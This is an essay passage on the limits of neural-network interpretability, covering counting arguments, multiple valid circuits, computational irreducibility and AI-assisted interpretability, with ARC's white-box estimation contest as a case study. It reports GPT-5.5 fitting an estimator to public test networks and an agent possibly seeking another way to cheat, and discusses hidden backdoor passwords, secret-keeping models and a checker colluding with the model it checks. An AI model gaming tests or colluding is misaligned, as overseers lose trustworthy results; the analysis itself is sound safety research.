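Fewer than $2^k$ explanations are shorter than $k$ bits. There are $2^{1024}$ functions that assign yes or no to each of 1,024 inputs, and writing out any one of them as a table takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than $2^{1014}$ explanations are shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,024 has an exact explanation more than ten bits shorter than its table.

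Approximate explanations of a typical function are also poor, though less poor than Rao claims. He says that for nearly all functions of this kind, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong, but his proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. For a table of a million random answers, an explanation could store 600,000 of them and answer "no" to the other 400,000 inputs. About half of those guesses would be wrong, so it would get only about 20% of all the answers wrong.

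The central theorem is correct, but it guarantees only a single error and doesn't show where that error falls. Suppose a model handles 40-bit codes by a simple rule, except for one code. Specifying the exception takes about 40 bits, and an explanation that leaves it out is wrong on about one input in a trillion. This omission is harmless if the exception is an obsolete product number, but not if it is a password that makes the model ignore its safety training, because an auditor would need to know the password.

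Such an error may not show up at all in an average over ordinary inputs. If the password never appears in the data, the explanation that omits it has an average error of zero. Rao's claim that a simpler explanation must also have some average error therefore fails when certain inputs never occur.

Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a function's output changes only gradually, a table can approximate it by dividing each input's range into ten parts and recording one value for every combination. That takes 100 values for two inputs and $10^{100}$ for a hundred. But this shows only that such a table is enough, not that a shorter explanation is impossible. The average of a hundred numbers also changes gradually, and it can be explained in one line. Rao also gives a minimum error for short explanations of every gradual function. This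 can't be right, because a function that always outputs 5 is gradual and a short explanation describes it exactly.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a questionable measure of what people can understand. By this measure, a Go network trained by self-play may be very simple, even though the short program that trains it doesn't explain any of its moves. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. This is a fair warning against demanding all three for every possible system, but the limit for a particular system depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general.

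### Many explanations that fit

If several explanations fit a network equally well, finding one of them may not reveal how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test the candidate explanations (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned "exclusive or", answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

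They first ran every circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that gave perfect answers. They then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and kept every set of labels that was consistent with the activations. This left 45,543 sets of labels, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between inputs to look for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

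A made-up network with four neurons shows how this can happen. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and

$$P = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad S = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The output is $0.5P - Q + 0.5R + 0.5S$, and the network answers yes if this is above 0.25.

| Inputs | $P, Q, R, S$ | Full output | With only $P$ and $Q$ | With only $R$ and $S$ |
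|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who finds $P$ and $Q$ will report that the network checks for "at least one, but not both", while someone who finds $R$ and $S$ will report that it checks for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each circuit alone gives the correct answer on every input. The labels are also ambiguous. $P$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it means "at least one" if any value above 0 counts as true and "both" if only values above 1 do. Either label is consistent with the full network's answers.

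A stricter test removes part of the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. The complete account of this network is that it does both things at once, and a researcher who knows only about $P$ and $Q$ will wrongly predict that removing them breaks the network. The test would not settle the choice between the two labels for $P$.

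They then trained many more networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. When they started from circuits, the median number of readings they found rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, since they skipped circuits that used most of a network. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they could examine only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

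#### Whether one explanation has to be the right one

Some philosophers of science would not see these numbers as a problem. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and think that explanations at different levels can all be correct. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the level and purpose of the explanation in advance, and still found candidate explanations that describe the network as taking different steps. A pragmatic researcher can reply that this doesn't matter if the candidates predict behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

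Choosing the simplest explanation does not always settle which one to accept, because candidates can tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can decide between them. A simple illustration is a network with two identical neurons, either of which is enough, though the choice hardly matters here because both do the same job. The paper adds that ambiguity is especially a problem for people who believe a network really implements one particular algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out.

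Competing explanations matter in practice when they disagree about something people need to know. If two circuits imply different effects from a repair, researchers can make the repair and observe the result. But the ambiguity may be permanent if the circuits disagree only about an input that nobody can construct, and it could concern the behaviour that a safety auditor worries about.

#### The same question in language models

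In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers searched for circuits separately with rare and common tokens and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

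The circuits for different groups of tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. However, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and the connections shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable descriptions of a single mechanism, which copies both rare and common tokens. Their tests were able to detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

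This makes non-uniqueness look much less threatening, but it may not apply widely. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. That study varied the method, whereas the earlier one varied the words, so both can be right. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

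*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits with little overlap that all reproduce the model's behaviour almost exactly, which suggests that some alternatives are unavoidable. This is partly because a model's components can have far more subsets than distinguishable totals. Suppose 40 components each add between −1 and 1 to an answer's score. They have about a trillion subsets, but every total lies between −40 and 40. If differences below 0.001 don't affect the answer, there are only about 80,000 distinguishable totals, so on average nearly 14 million subsets share each one. Such coincidences become rarer when a circuit has to match the model on many varied inputs, which is a good reason to test circuits on more than one kind of prompt.

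### Computations without a shortcut

All these results assume that a shorter account exists. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, doubts that one usually does. He bases his case on computational irreducibility in his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* A computation is irreducible if nobody can learn its result with much less work than carrying out every step.

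Many computations are reducible. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, so one can tell that $7^{1000}$ ends in 1 without multiplying anything. The standard example of a computation that seems irreducible is a grid of black and white cells that grows row by row under a rule known as rule 30:

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left} \oplus (\text{centre or right}).$$

The three cells on the right-hand side are from the row above, black counts as 1, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or". Starting from a single black cell, the middle column goes black, black, white, black, black, black, and continues with no evident pattern. Nobody knows a quick way to find the middle cell of the millionth row.

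Wolfram trained grids of this general kind. Each position could follow one of two rules, and he wanted a pattern that would start from one black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. He changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Different runs found different solutions. Most looked intricate, and he could find no mechanism in them. A person can easily build a simple solution by using the second rule at just one well-chosen position, but the random changes normally didn't produce it.

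From this and similar examples, Wolfram concludes that training finds some complicated computation that "just happens to achieve the right results" rather than building mechanisms, much as a builder might make a wall from whatever stones are lying around. One can trace every step of such a system, but he expects no general account of why it works. He also thinks a system restricted to understandable computations would lose much of its power.

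Wolfram argues from examples and doesn't prove that his trained grids are irreducible. He infers it mainly from how complicated they look, which can be misleading, as the addition network showed. His experiments do show that training on a task with a simple solution can produce a system that doesn't use that solution. This is a reason to doubt that a network will be as simple as its task.

Some features of an irreducible system can still be predicted exactly. Under rule 30, the outermost cells of every row are black and the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide. Wolfram calls such facts pockets of reducibility and says that every irreducible system has some. He isn't sure that the pockets in neural networks will involve anything people care about. The curve detectors and the circuit for closing quotation marks suggest that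 at least a few do.

Irreducibility probably matters more for long tasks than for single answers. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and running them takes so little computation that researchers don't need a faster way to find the token. Over thousands of tokens, each token becomes part of the input for the next, just as each row of the grid determines the one below. If that process is irreducible, even someone who understood every layer might have to run the model to find out what it eventually produces.

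### Limits on all networks and limits on trained ones

The hardness theorems would hold even if every network ever trained were easy to explain. Applying them to real models would require a proof that training tends to produce networks as hard to explain as the ones that encode puzzles. Trained networks also come with information that the formal problem leaves out, such as their training data and earlier checkpoints. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, for instance, allows for an algorithm that follows the network throughout training.

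The counting argument doesn't apply to practical networks, because none of them computes a typical function. There are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a full table of yes-or-no answers would need that many bits. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 16 million bits, which makes every such network extremely simple compared with the table.

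Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, counted explanations of trained networks, so their results are direct evidence about what training produces, though only for very small networks. The number of explanations rose with the size of the network but fell with the number of tasks it learned at once, up to four. Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so the counts don't show which effect would be stronger in them.

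Wolfram's examples are also trained systems, but people can change how systems are trained. Gao and colleagues' sparse models, for example, have smaller circuits than ordinary models but need far more computation. Wolfram's trade-off suggests there would be some drawback, but nobody has proved how large it has to be.

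## Whether AI systems can do the explaining

Large networks are hard to explain partly because of the amount of work involved. A person can describe one feature or trace how a model produced one answer, and none of the theorems about circuits rules this out. But a large model has millions of features, and AI systems might be able to repeat these steps far more often than people can.

### How much work there is

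The number of features in this back-of-envelope calculation comes from Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the other quantities are guesses. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Task | Time for each | Total hours | Years of work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe 30 million features | 10 minutes | 5 million | 2,500 |
| Check 100 connections for every feature | 1 minute | 50 million | 25,000 |
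| Trace 5,000 prompts | 3 hours | 15,000 | 7.5 |

Eight people could trace the 5,000 prompts in a year, though these would be a tiny fraction of what users ask. No research group could complete the other two tasks. If a language model could write a description for one cent (another guess), all 30 million would cost $300,000. People or AI systems would then have to check whether the descriptions were true.

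### Scoring a description

The usual way to automate both writing and testing descriptions of neurons uses two language models. The first is given texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a description. The second is given only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. A program then compares the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose the description is "days of the week":

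| Token | Monday | we | met | Friday | then | Easter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows, which would be 1 if they rose and fell in exact proportion, is 0.88. This score is high even though the description is wrong about one of the three tokens that activate the neuron. A better description might be "dates in the calendar".

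OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, when it had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. Scores for sparse autoencoder features can now be high. They reached 0.90 out of 1 in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but partly random autoencoders scored almost as high.

The choice of test text also matters. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a random page will probably not activate it, so testers have to include passages where they know it is active. Suppose they mix these with random passages, and the feature responds only to Texan law. The description "legal writing" will score very well, because few random passages are about law. To expose the mistake, the testers would need passages about the law of other states.

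A correlation of 0.88 also leaves about 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Leo Gao's stricter test puts the predicted activations back into the model, which would pass that error on to every later layer.

### Agents and models that answer questions

An investigating agent, which is a language model with tools for running experiments, can gather evidence beyond the fixed set of texts that a labeling model works from. If its first label for a neuron is "days of the week", it could test a sentence about Easter and widen the label if the neuron responds. It could then suppress the neuron to see whether the model being studied stops naming dates, which would provide causal evidence that the scoring method lacks.

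In another approach, researchers train a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language, rather than produce labels. For a training example, they might run the other model on a customer's request for a refund, record its activations, and pair them with the question "What does the customer want?" and the right answer. Barez and colleagues call the model that answers the questions an activation verbaliser.

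The verbaliser may answer correctly without revealing anything about what the target model concluded, because the activations carry much of the original text and it can work out the answer from that. A better test uses a fact that is in the target model but not in the text. For example, researchers could train a model to keep a word secret and see whether the verbaliser names it. They could ask the same question about a model with no secret word to measure how often the verbaliser guesses it by chance.

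Planted secrets are a favourable case, like the planted flaws in the exercise Amodei described, because the researchers already know the right answer. No one has that knowledge when investigating whether an ordinary model is deceiving its users.

### A contest with a known answer

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest company AIcrowd began a contest that lets AI systems work on a problem with checkable answers. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and estimates the average output of its neurons over Gaussian inputs. ARC hopes to improve on its own methods, which break down in deeper networks.

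The organisers find the reference answer by running each network on a very large number of inputs. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the permitted arithmetic it uses, and lower is better. Any share below one tenth counts as one tenth. An entry with an error of 21.3 billionths that uses about a quarter of the permitted arithmetic scores about 5.4 billionths. AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning the final entries on new networks.

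ARC allows any method in its contest but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic, with no sampling. It encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like, and it held the contest partly to see how far these models can get on a research problem with a clear score.

The first phase went against ARC's expectation. It used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

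Public scores for the first phase come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of what other entrants published. Those for the second phase come from *Everything we tried* (504aldo), an entrant's account of his own method. The two phases used different networks, so their scores are not comparable.

| Phase | Method | Score in billionths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sampling with the whole budget | About 650 |
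| 1 | Team Puffi: 66,048 carefully arranged inputs, plus a correction | 91 |
| 1 | Team Puffi: no sampling | 1,650 |
| 2 | Plain sampling | About 1,200 |
| 2 | ARC's example program, which tracks means and covariances | 393 |
| 2 | 504aldo: no sampling | 5.4 |

Mechanistic estimation beat plain sampling by a factor of about 200 in the second phase, and 504aldo was only around tenth on the public board. The change of network probably explains much of the reversal. jamesrahenry compared a basic mechanistic method with sampling at 35 combinations of width and depth. The two performed about equally at the size used in the first phase, but at a width of 1,024 the mechanistic method did not fall behind before a depth of 48.

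These results are provisional because the second phase closes on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating entries from the first phase when the second opened. Two entries had led the first public leaderboard with scores of about 0.1 and 1.5 billionths, but a final rescoring removed them, and nobody has publicly explained how they scored so well. By the time of the rescoring, one entrant had published a detailed argument about what kind of method could be at the top.

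### What the language models did

504aldo reports that Claude wrote every line of his estimator, the scripts for his experiments and the log of findings. He chose the directions, ran the experiments, read the results and decided what to submit. He lists 25 ideas that failed, with a measurement for each, and marks which of Claude's explanations nobody has validated.

One of these concerns the step that cut his error from about 42 to 22 billionths. His method needs information about the fourth cumulant, but carrying it through the network took too much computation. He found that most of a large table of this information was close to a constant times the table of covariances, so one number per layer could replace it. Claude offered a reason why the two tables should match in this way, but 504aldo calls the question open.

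Another entrant tested the rule before building on it. In that entrant's program, the match was almost perfect at the first layer and had nearly vanished by the fifteenth, whereas 504aldo had reported that it improved with depth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different tables and that he had mixed up values from before and after the ReLU in his own account, which he then corrected. Both entrants now know that the rule describes one program and isn't a general fact about fourth cumulants.

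In the first phase, a different entrant left almost all the research to language models, including the ideas and the experiments. When the score suddenly improved, the entrant asked a second model to investigate, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test networks. The entrant banned this and added checks. Later, Anthropic's Fable, which was directing other agents, began generating its own test networks, and the entrant could not tell whether Fable was gathering data or looking for another way to cheat.

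The finished estimator scored about 275 billionths by the entrant's own measurements, better than plain sampling but well behind Team Puffi. The models also recorded 69 abandoned ideas. jamesrahenry notes that three of the programs that summarised the experiments mixed up two kinds of error, which reversed at least one verdict. The raw results were correct, so the mistake could be found and corrected.

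Automated research can also put a great deal of effort into something useless. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), which lists Claude Opus 5 as an author, presents an estimator built around a learned component. About ninety experiments went into that component, and it took up 61% of the program's counted arithmetic. When Pepper deleted it, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure.

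All this is good evidence that language models can do much of the work on a well-defined research problem under human direction. It is weaker evidence that they can explain a language model. The contest's networks are random, so they contain no learned concepts, and entrants can check whether a change has helped by looking at a single number. There is no such number for judging a description of how a model comes to refuse a request.

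### Checking and finding

An optimist can accept that AI systems make mistakes and argue that people only need to check their work, which is often much easier than doing it. For example, finding a small circuit that gives a network's answer to one input may be infeasible, but testing a proposed circuit on that input takes a single run. Developing an estimator for the contest may take months, but anyone with enough computing power can test it on new networks. GPT-5.5's cheating could not have succeeded in AIcrowd's final evaluation on unseen networks, whatever the second model had said about it.

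People can also check descriptions by sampling them. Reading 1,000 of the 30 million at ten minutes each would take one person about a month, and would show the share of wrong ones to within about three percentage points. This is enough to reject a bad method, but not to find rare errors. If 300 of the descriptions hid something dangerous, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

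Checking everything would therefore require a second machine, and sceptics can object that this only moves trust from one opaque system to another. The objection matters more if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the descriptions, or 3 million, are wrong and the checker normally catches 90% of those. If its misses are unrelated to the first model's errors, 300,000 wrong descriptions remain. If half of the errors come from a flaw that both models share, the checker misses all of those, and about 1.65 million remain.

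Language models may well share misconceptions, because developers train many of them on similar data. One entrant in the first phase, who says he did not write or edit any code himself, suggested that so many teams had arrived at similar methods partly because they were using the same models, though good mathematics could also have led them there. If a checker deliberately helped the first model, the problem would be worse, because the checker's errors would fall where they did the most harm.

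The optimist's argument is strongest where people can check a result without trusting either model, for example by taking a measurement or using a simple program to verify a proof. The contest allows this because the organisers can run each network many times. But for the rare catastrophes that ARC ultimately cares about, no feasible number of runs would provide a reference answer. People would have to rely on a method's record on easier questions, or on understanding why it works.

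### Who understands

Suppose a machine holds an explanation of a network that is as long as several novels, and a person reads a one-page summary. One test of whether the person understands the network is what they can work out without the machine. For example, someone who knows the one-sentence account of the pizza method can work out that the network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. If they have to ask the machine about each new case, they have at best reliable information, like a patient who knows their diagnosis but no medicine.

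People often depend on experts. No single person understands everything about an airliner, but for each part there is someone who understands it and could explain it to another engineer. If only a machine can follow an explanation, there may be no such person. The entrant who left the research to language models tried having them write lessons to teach him the subject, but gave up because he thought it wouldn't be worthwhile. Quite possibly, nobody fully understands how his estimator works.

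A good score doesn't require understanding, either. After 504aldo published his program, a commenter counted 13 exact copies entered under other people's accounts. Others did learn from it. One entrant studied his breakdown of the costs, changed one number in the code, and reduced the score by about 3.5%.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, the first edition of jamesrahenry's digest, gives another reason why much may stay unexplained. It cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. Prizes for the best score gave the leaders a reason not to share their methods. The digest was itself produced partly by a language model, and the reports it summarizes were often written with AI help.

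ARC offers separate prizes for ideas that improve its understanding of estimation. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* says ARC is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code", but welcomes code from language models if people can decipher it. This is consistent with ARC not expecting people to read its explanations of networks, because a person can understand a method without understanding everything it produces. Someone who knows why long multiplication works can trust a computer's product of two 100-digit numbers without following each step. If people understood an estimation method that well, they could rely on it for networks whose explanations they could never read, though they still wouldn't know what those networks had learned.
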